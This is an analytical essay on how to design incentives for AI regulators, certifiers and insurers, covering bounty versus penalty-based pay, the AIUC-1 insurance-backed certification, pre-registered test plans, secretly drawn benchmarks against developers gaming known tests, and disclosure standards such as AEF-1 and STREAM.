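In the model, a private regulator can spend 1 on better tools and staff, which gives it a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company. If it doesn't invest, it catches none. AI companies race in pairs to be first with a new system. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster, and it has to slow down if its regulator catches it. Companies see whether their regulator has invested before they decide how to behave. Over time, regulators and companies copy their most successful peers.

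Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to pay the regulators. A bounty rewards them only for catching unsafe companies. What they call a vigilant incentive goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from a regulator that missed unsafe behavior. With each payment set at 1.2, the formulas in the paper give these profits:

| How companies behave | Bounty, regulator invests | Bounty, regulator doesn't invest | Vigilant pay, regulator invests | Vigilant pay, regulator doesn't invest |
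|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safely only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties for catching violations don't keep regulators investing in the tools to catch them. When a regulator invests, its companies learn to behave safely. The regulator then earns no bounties and can't recover the cost of its tools, so it stops investing, and the companies go back to skipping safety work. Raising the bounty doesn't solve this, because a regulator that deters every violation still collects nothing.

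Vigilant pay rewards regulators for deterring violations. A regulator that invests keeps its payment of 1.2 when the companies comply, while one that doesn't invest misses their violations and loses the payment. If a regulator that doesn't invest catches no violators, the payment only has to exceed the cost of investing to make investing worthwhile.

This result depends on companies reacting to the regulator. If companies always behave safely, a regulator makes more by not investing, and some regulators in the model become complacent until unsafe behavior returns. If companies always behave unsafely, a payment of 1.2 is too small to make investment worthwhile, because a regulator with a 60 percent chance of catching each company catches both companies in a pair only 36 percent of the time. The payment would have to exceed 2.8. Bova and colleagues warn against paying that much in most cases,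 because regulators would then keep slowing companies down even where the risk was low and society would prefer faster progress.

Bounties also tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations, particularly when companies are behaving well. Bova and colleagues point out that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if the regulators who report the most violations later get the best work. Evaluators of frontier models receive attention for alarming results, which could also act as a hidden bounty.

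Paying certifiers for finding planted flaws avoids part of the problem. The overseer decides how many flaws to plant, so there are still flaws to find when developers behave well. Because the overseer knows what it planted, a certifier can't collect payment for an invented flaw.

Vigilant pay is difficult because the government has to know what the regulator missed. In the model, the government always finds out, and Bova and colleagues accept that this would require it to have its own up-to-date knowledge of AI and to monitor AI companies itself. If the government discovered only one miss in ten, a regulator that didn't invest would keep its payment nine times out of ten, and the payment would have to exceed 10 instead of 1 to make investing worthwhile.

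In the two-test example, a bonus that the certifier loses after a discovered false pass would have to be about 2,240 per evaluation, the same as the penalty. Certifiers using the hard test would keep it 99 percent of the time, so the overseer would pay an average of about 2,200 on top of the fee for a test that costs 40 to run. Withholding a bonus is easier than collecting a fine from a bankrupt firm, but when false passes are rarely discovered, the bonus is worth paying only if the harm from a false pass is very large.

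### The case for insurers

Insurers could avoid some of these problems. If an insurer misses a flaw in a system it tests and covers, it pays the resulting claims, and no overseer has to fine it. With the costs and income of the two-test example, an insurer would choose the hard test if it expected to pay more than 224 in claims on each flawed system it covered. AI Frontiers recommends mandatory insurance because it puts the insurer's own capital behind the assessment.

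The Institute for Law & AI says that once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains directly from anything that lowers the risk. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence* that insurers also have a reason to avoid requirements that are too strict or have little to do with the real risks, because nobody would buy the insurance.

Insurers have made other technologies safer. Dattani's co-founder, Rune Kvist, cites the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which set building standards and sent inspectors to check houses. According to Trout, car insurers developed crash tests long before the American government did, and later lobbied for mandatory airbags. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on the results.

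Trout, who works at AIUC (which didn't fund the research), is more cautious than this record might suggest. Buying insurance also reduces a company's reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for its accidents. Insurance improves safety only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for small, frequent spills sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while cover for large oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

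### When insurers don't look closely

A liability insurer pays the damages its client owes, which may be much less than the harm the client caused. It can save money by making lawsuits harder to win instead of making accidents rarer. Trout cites research which found that cyber insurers helped clients hire lawyers who buried damaging information. An AI insurer might similarly discourage an informative test because a bad result could be used as evidence in court. Trout argues that strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, would leave less room for such tactics. If the law imposes no liability, a liability insurer has almost nothing to pay. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance will probably not work without liability.

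Harm that appears late is as much a problem for insurers as for courts. People exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s brought their largest lawsuits decades later. An underwriter can win business now by charging too little for such risks and leave a successor to handle the claims.

In a new market, insurers often prefer to sell small policies, exclude the worst risks and learn what to charge from the claims that come in. Competition can make this worse, since a low price brings in both customers and data. An insurer that pays to help a client become safer may also lose that client to a rival with a lower premium. Some concentrated insurance markets, such as the one for nuclear power, have done more to prevent losses.

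Trout compares two possible insurance requirements for AI. The weaker one would apply to many companies and many kinds of harm, with policies of about $100 million that could exclude catastrophes. Insurers would do little testing for each client, and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. The stronger one would require only the few companies at the frontier to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes from a financially strong outside insurer.

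Trout expects that ordinary insurers would refuse to sell policies much above $500 million, so the government would have to press developers to set up a jointly owned insurer or press insurance companies to pool the risk. An insurer owned by developers would have specialist staff and a strong reason to prevent losses. But its owners would also be its clients, which is close to the conflict of interest the scheme is meant to remove. Trout answers that members of such insurers have usually monitored one another because they share the losses.

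Many insurers are moving away from covering AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that in January Verisk published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Most US commercial insurers use Verisk's standard wording. One concern is that many businesses rely on the same few models, so a single flaw could produce claims from thousands of clients at once. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a government database of AI incidents, because insurers lack the data to set prices. It also recommends a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb.

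### Insurance money without monitoring

Even when insurers provide more money, buyers may learn nothing about quality from it. Bauer (2026) shows this in *Insuring the Fallback*, using a model of professional firms, such as radiology practices, whose staff are supposed to catch an AI system's mistakes. The certificate in this model is the firm's own pledge to pay damages if a mistake gets through, so the results apply to AI certification only by analogy.

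A good firm catches more mistakes than a bad one, so it expects to pay less often on the same pledge. This difference lets clients tell the two apart, but only for jobs within a certain range of value. If a job is worth too little, a good firm won't bother to make the pledge, and if it is worth too much, a bad firm will make it too. The widest range that one pledge can cover is proportional to

$$W+(1+\lambda)\,m\,K$$

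Here *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the insurer's, λ is the insurer's markup and *m* is the probability that the insurer's audit reveals whether the firm is good. With illustrative values of 1.2 for *W*, 1.8 for *K* and 0.25 for λ, the expression equals 3.45 if the audit always works, 2.21 if it works 45 percent of the time and 1.20 if there is no audit.

Without an audit, the insurer's money drops out of the formula. A firm that passes 90 percent of its liability to an insurer can promise ten times as much in damages. But it pays only a tenth of them itself, and a bad firm pays the same premium as a good one, so the larger promise is no more useful for telling them apart. Adding unmonitored capital can shift the range towards more valuable jobs but can't widen it.

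Bauer also finds that an insurer acting alone would not audit. If it charges good and bad firms the same premium, it makes extra profit on the good ones, and an audit would end that. If it already charges certified firms a lower premium because it expects them to be good, an audit would cost money and earn it nothing.

This finding is limited by two of the model's assumptions. An audit in the model doesn't reduce losses on policies already sold, though reducing those losses is one of the main reasons to expect insurers to monitor their clients. The model also treats the insurer's pricing method as fixed, whereas a real insurer might use audits to attract the best clients from its rivals. The result on capital is more useful to a buyer of AI systems. A certificate backed by a $50 million policy provides little information about the system if the insurer never examined it and charges every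 client the same.

### AIUC-1

The start-up AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company) combines certification with insurance. It launched publicly in July 2025, when Kvist, its chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls for areas such as security, reliability and privacy.

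AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified clients. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, collects evidence and writes the reports. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), the tests draw on more than 5,000 scenarios, though many are variations on the same attack. A certificate lasts 12 months, as long as the agent passes new tests of its behavior every quarter. Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so it also has a financial interest in the market.

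The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares the arrangement to credit ratings that the issuer pays for. If an agent fails, AIUC can lose an insurance sale as well as a certification client. The client also chooses the auditor and decides which agent, tools and uses the certificate will cover. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society.

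AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hit AIUC itself. Dattani told the interviewer, who had invested in AIUC, that insurers don't want lax standards "because they're the ones paying". This is a better answer than the rating agencies had, since they did not insure the bonds they rated, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears.

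Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. A partner company issues the policies and pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on claims staying low. Suppose each client pays a premium of 100, and AIUC keeps 15 of it, plus another 5 per client if none of them has a large claim that year. AIUC would profit from adding a doubtful 50th client as long as that client's chance of a large claim was below 8 percent. If such a claim would cost the partner 10,000, the partner would want to refuse the client at any chance above about 0.8 percent. These commission terms are invented, but they show how a certifier can lose money when there are large claims and still be much less cautious than the company that pays them.

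The partner could make up for this by checking AIUC's tests or refusing to cover doubtful clients. If it relies on AIUC's results, it may not discover that the tests were too easy until claims arrive.

The insurance is also optional. When a client buys only the certificate, AIUC pays nothing if the agent later causes harm, so only concern for its reputation stops it from being lenient. AIUC could strengthen its founders' argument by certifying only agents that it also insures, and by paying a fixed share of every claim itself.

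The quarterly tests will challenge the argument most. If a certified agent fails one, AIUC must either withdraw the certificate and risk losing the client, or give the client time to fix the problem while buyers continue to rely on the certificate. Mindgard reports that AIUC has published no procedure for this.

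## Setting the tests and publishing what was done

Even where insurance backs the certificate, as it can with AIUC, many clients will still choose and pay their certifiers. Another group of reforms leaves this arrangement in place but limits the certifier's freedom to pick easy tests. An overseer can require certain tests, make the certifier commit to a plan in advance, draw some of the tests at random, or make the certifier publish what it did. The certifier still gains from a pass under all of these rules, so they help only if they stop it from choosing easy tests or let other people see that it did.

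### A required minimum

The simplest rule is a list of tests that every certifier has to run. In the two-test example, requiring the hard test would take away the more profitable option. Competitors would have to run the hard test too, so the certifier could raise its fee to cover the cost.

A required test also makes leniency riskier for a certifier. If it can't choose an easier test, it has to report a false result to help a failing client, as Gujarat's auditors did. A poor choice of test is a matter of judgment, but anyone who repeats a test can catch a false result, so required tests need back-checks.

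A weak list of required tests makes every audit weak, as New York City's required calculation for hiring software shows. For advanced AI, nobody is sure what a strong list would contain. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. According to AISI, France's national institute for AI evaluation suggests that evaluators with limited resources first establish what is relevant to the decision at hand, which would at least keep a required list short.

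The rule also has to say how many cases a test must include. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate a company that reports on its own system and an auditor who allows for sampling error. If the company says its system is right 60 percent of the time and the true figure is 55, the auditor can detect the exaggeration with 1,000 cases, because the margin of error is 3 percentage points. With 100 cases, the margin is nearly 10 points, and the auditor can't distinguish the exaggeration from sampling error. One remedy Burnat and Davidson simulate is a minimum sample size.

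### A plan fixed before the results

Before testing begins, a certifier could file a dated plan with the overseer. The plan would name the version of the system, the risks, the tests, the computing budget, the pass mark and the number of attempts. The certifier could change the plan later but would have to record each change and the reason. If TÜV SÜD's subsidiary had filed a minimum safety factor of 1.3 for the Brumadinho dam, it would have had to explain lowering that minimum to 1.05.

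A plan also stops a certifier from running several tests and reporting only the best result. Thirty percent of flawed systems pass the hard test, but 66 percent would pass if a certifier privately tried three independent versions and reported only the most favorable result.

The best-known evidence for registration comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Researchers had publicly registered all 25 later trials in advance, and only 2 of those found one. The study compared two periods and was not an experiment, so other changes in medicine could explain part of the drop.

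Registration can't make an easy plan harder, so the overseer has to read plans and reject weak ones. Registration also suits routine tests better than red-teaming, where testers choose each step based on what they have just seen. Brundage and colleagues want a standard process that still lets auditors choose their methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge. For red-teaming, a plan could fix the hours and the question but leave the steps open.

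The plan should list the access the developer has agreed to give. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that clear access rights make it harder for a developer to restrict access midway or stop evaluators from following up a worrying finding. It also warns that evaluators may not be able to foresee every kind of access they will need.

### Drawing tests at random

If developers know which tests are coming, they can concentrate on those and neglect everything else. *Strategic Evaluation: Incentivizing AI Capability Coverage with Private Benchmarks* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem as a game. The evaluator has tests for only some of the tasks that matter to society, but wants a model that does well on all of them. It announces how it will select the tests and calculate the score. The developer then trains the model it expects to score best, and the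 evaluator runs the tests.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing from improving on any other task. Truong and colleagues prove that no scoring rule based on such a set can guarantee the best model for society, because an important task could always be missing from the set. The problem remains even if the developer never sees the questions, because it can train for the tasks they represent.

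An invented example shows how a secret draw helps. Suppose ten tasks matter equally and the evaluator has tests for six. The developer can build a narrow model that scores 90 percent on those six and 20 percent on the other four, or a broad model that scores 80 percent on all ten. If the evaluator publishes the tests, the developer builds the narrow model, which averages only 62 percent across the ten tasks.

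Suppose the evaluator keeps its tests secret and draws one at random after the developer has built the model. A developer that considers all ten tasks equally likely expects 62 percent from the narrow model and 80 percent from the broad one, so it builds the broad one. It will do so as long as it thinks the chance of facing one of the other four tasks is more than one in seven. The developer doesn't know that the evaluator has no tests for those four.

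The paper's main result limits how much society loses when the evaluator draws a single task:

$$\text{loss}\le 4B\times \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi)$$

The loss is the difference in value to society between the best possible model and the one the developer builds. μ is the importance of each task, and π̃ is how likely the developer thinks the evaluator is to test it. TV is the total variation distance between μ and π̃, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't overlap at all. *B* is the largest difference between any two models' scores on one task. The more closely the developer's expectations about the test match the importance of the tasks to society, the less society can lose, and it loses nothing if they match exactly.

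The bound is loose. The loss can never be larger than *B*, so the formula adds nothing once the distance reaches 0.25. In the example, the developer switches to the narrow model at a distance of about 0.26. At that distance, the formula allows a loss of 62 percentage points, while the actual loss is 18.

One randomly drawn task also gives a noisy score. Drawing more tasks reduces the noise but reveals more of the evaluator's tasks to the developer. In the example, suppose the developer initially thinks all ten tasks are equally likely and updates its beliefs as the paper assumes. After *m* draws, all from the same six tasks, it puts the chance of facing one of the other four at 4/(10 + *m*). This falls below one in seven at the 19th draw, so the developer switches to the narrow model after 19 rounds if the evaluator draws one task per round, or after four rounds if the evaluator draws six.

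For a developer that knows every task and starts with accurate beliefs, the general limit after *t* rounds of *k* tasks each is

$$\text{loss}\le 4B\times\frac{kt}{kt+|F|}$$

where |*F*| is the number of possible tasks. The limit rises with every round, so a secret draw from an unchanging pool gradually loses its value. Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep looking for missing tasks, for example through user complaints and reports of failures, and keep adding tests for them.

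They checked these ideas in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. They estimated eight underlying skills from 48 AI systems' answers to 13,542 questions. The simulated evaluator knew of four of the skills and could use 90 of the 400 tasks in the pool. The simulated developer had a fixed amount of effort to divide among the skills.

When the evaluator published its tests, the developer's model fell short of the best possible one, however many tests the evaluator used. When the evaluator drew its tests in secret, a developer that knew about nearly all the skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best. A developer that knew about fewer skills did worse. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its pool, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks per round. If the evaluator kept correcting the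 pool, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from publishing many tasks and rarely updating them. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks work this way by default.

The skills came from real test results, but the developers and their choices were simulated. The experiment therefore can't show whether a real company would train its models more broadly if it faced secret tests.

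### Who makes the draw

Truong and colleagues assume that the evaluator wants what is best for society. A certifier that hopes its client will pass doesn't fit that assumption, and keeping its tests private would make its bias harder to see, because nobody else would know how easy they were. They acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce accountability. Their results therefore help against a certifier's own bias only if someone else fills the pool of tests and draws from it.

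Suppose an overseer has a pool of 40 tests, 10 of them informative, and a certifier has to run eight. A certifier that chooses its own tests can avoid all 10 informative ones, but if the overseer draws the eight at random, the chance that none is informative is 8 percent. If the certifier can then drop any two of the eight as technically unsuitable, the chance that it can avoid every informative test rises to 69 percent. The overseer should therefore replace any dropped test with another random one and publish the certifier's reason for dropping it.

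The overseer also has to keep the draw secret for long enough. In one of Burnat and Davidson's simulations, an auditor checks a company in 4 of 12 reporting periods, and the company exaggerates its results only when it expects no check. If the company knows the schedule, the auditor never sees an exaggerated result, even when the four periods are picked at random. The auditor began to see them once the company no longer knew which periods would be checked. For AI certification, this suggests revealing the tests only after the client hands over the final version of its system.

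Public bodies can set and run the tests. In July, NIST (2026) described AITE, a program in which developers volunteer their models for testing on unseen data. NIST supplies the data, metrics and scoring in a closed environment, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). These tasks test how well models perform, so the program doesn't yet help find dangerous capabilities or misbehavior.

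### AEF-1 and other disclosure rules

Disclosure leaves the choice of tests to the certifier but gives outsiders a chance to judge that choice. A report could state the version tested, the risks left out, the staff hours, the access requested and refused, the elicitation methods and budget, every failed attempt and every dropped test. Most of this would fit on a page or two. A buyer could then tell a certificate based on 20 hours of testing from one based on 400.

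A report that withholds evidence can still show readers where the gaps are. In its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) listed internal documents it had seen. It also disclosed that it had asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions its assessment depended on, and that it could not yet publish the answers.

AEF-1 is the main disclosure standard written for outside evaluators. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard on independence, access and transparency. METR and Transluce were among the first to use it, and SecureBio applies an expanded version to all its model assessments. Evaluators can publish a completed checklist with their reports, disclosing, for example, whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct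 competitors.

AEF-1 is most likely to expose an evaluator's choice to accept too little access, and some of the financial ties that could explain other easy choices. An evaluator could meet AEF-1's conditions on independence and access and still use a saturated benchmark or a small computing budget. Readers would notice only if the evaluator described its methods in enough detail.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard misses many conflicts of interest. Its question about employment covers only current jobs, whereas the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. One member of METR's team for its November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR could still accurately answer "No" to the employment question. Bak-Coleman's source for this is METR's own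 disclosures, so METR appears to have disclosed more than the checklist required.

AEF-1 also allows some ties to competitors if the evaluator discloses them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard can't address a developer's power over future access, which is the main thing an unpaid evaluator stands to lose.

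The AI Evaluator Forum went further in a September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories. It calls on evaluators to disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and on developers to limit redactions to a few categories and a fixed period. It also asks that evaluators be protected from retaliation, including through continued funding, when they choose reasonable methods that lead to unflattering results. The letter is not binding, but this protection addresses the pressure to pick easy tests more directly than AEF-1's checklist does.

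STREAM, another standard to which METR's staff contributed, covers what developers should report about their own chemical and biological weapons evaluations. This includes which version of the model they tested and how they tried to elicit its capabilities, so readers could notice if the version was unrepresentative or the elicitation was weak. A similar standard for certifiers would be useful, although AISI reports that evaluators are still discussing how flexible report templates should be.

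Each rule would leave some of the easy choices open:

| Rule | Easy choices it would prevent or expose | Easy choices it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Required minimum set | Leaving out a listed risk, or replacing a listed test with an easier one | Weak elicitation and unread transcripts |
| Registered plan | Moving the pass mark, or reporting only the best attempt | A plan that was easy from the start |
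| Random draw by an overseer | Picking tests that the client is likely to pass | Running the drawn tests badly |
| AEF-1 | Accepting too little access | Saturated tests, if the report gives few details |
| The forum's letter | Hiding methods, access or contract terms | Weak methods that readers can't recognise as weak |
| STREAM | Weak elicitation, or testing the wrong version | Anything outside chemical and biological risks |

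### When the checklist becomes the whole job

The main objection to these rules is that certifiers will do what the rules require and little else. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential risks.

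A long list of required tests may hurt careful certifiers the most. In the earlier example of a certifier with 100 hours to divide between visible tests and probing, the staff spent 64 hours probing when the client's reward for visible work was low and 16 when it was high. If a new rule required 60 hours of listed tests, staff with the low reward would have to cut their probing by 24 hours, to 40. Staff with the high reward already spend 84 hours on visible tests, so they could keep probing for 16, and the rule may improve the tests they run.

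Truong and colleagues' reasoning also applies, by analogy, to an overseer and a certifier. A certifier judged on a fixed, published list has no more reason than a developer to look beyond it. The overseer could therefore inspect a secret, random selection of the certifier's other work, such as its red-teaming notes or the transcripts it chose not to read.

Financial auditing shows why such selections should stay secret. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. They then revised the records of those audits. The case shows that people at a large firm thought it worth breaking the rules to find out where the inspectors would look, though it doesn't show how often auditors neglect work that nobody will inspect. The revisions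 are also a reason to save transcripts and test plans somewhere the certifier can't edit them.

The study cited earlier, in which auditors subject to PCAOB inspection did better work, suggests that inspection can still do more good than harm. It doesn't show whether the improvement extends to work that inspectors rarely check.

An overseer can also leave some testing unstandardised. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a proposal for European oversight of general-purpose AI, would have a public taskforce set evaluation standards and identify the evaluations for which standards don't improve safety. Red-teaming for new kinds of failure is an obvious candidate. A rule could reserve a share of testing hours for it and require certifiers to publish only how they used the time and what they found.

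### Publishing without giving away the answers

Disclosure can also ruin a good test. Suppose a certifier publishes the questions in the hard test and developers train on them, so that 90 percent of flawed systems pass instead of 30 percent. If 30 percent of systems are flawed, the information from the test falls from 0.34 bits to less than 0.01. Buyers would then learn almost nothing from a pass, even though the certifier ran the same test and published everything about it.

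Some details are also dangerous in themselves, such as questions about making biological weapons or methods for getting past a model's safety filters. According to AISI, Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, while withholding such details. Hours, access, budgets, pass marks and the number of failed attempts reveal little that a developer could train on, so certifiers could publish those at once. They could give the questions and transcripts to the overseer and release the harmless ones after replacing them.

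A certifier could misuse this exception by calling an easy test confidential. The overseer should therefore see the full test even when the public can't, and publish how well it separates sound systems from flawed ones. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest giving summaries or redacted reports to the public and complete reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

Replacing tests is slow and expensive. At the prices Chris Canal gave for unpublished vulnerabilities, 20 new hacking tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million. Preparing new tests for use can also take longer than inventing them. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public collection of AI benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. An overseer that can't refresh its pool of tests faster than that would do better to draw fewer tests each time and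 accept noisier scores, because large draws would soon show developers most of the pool.
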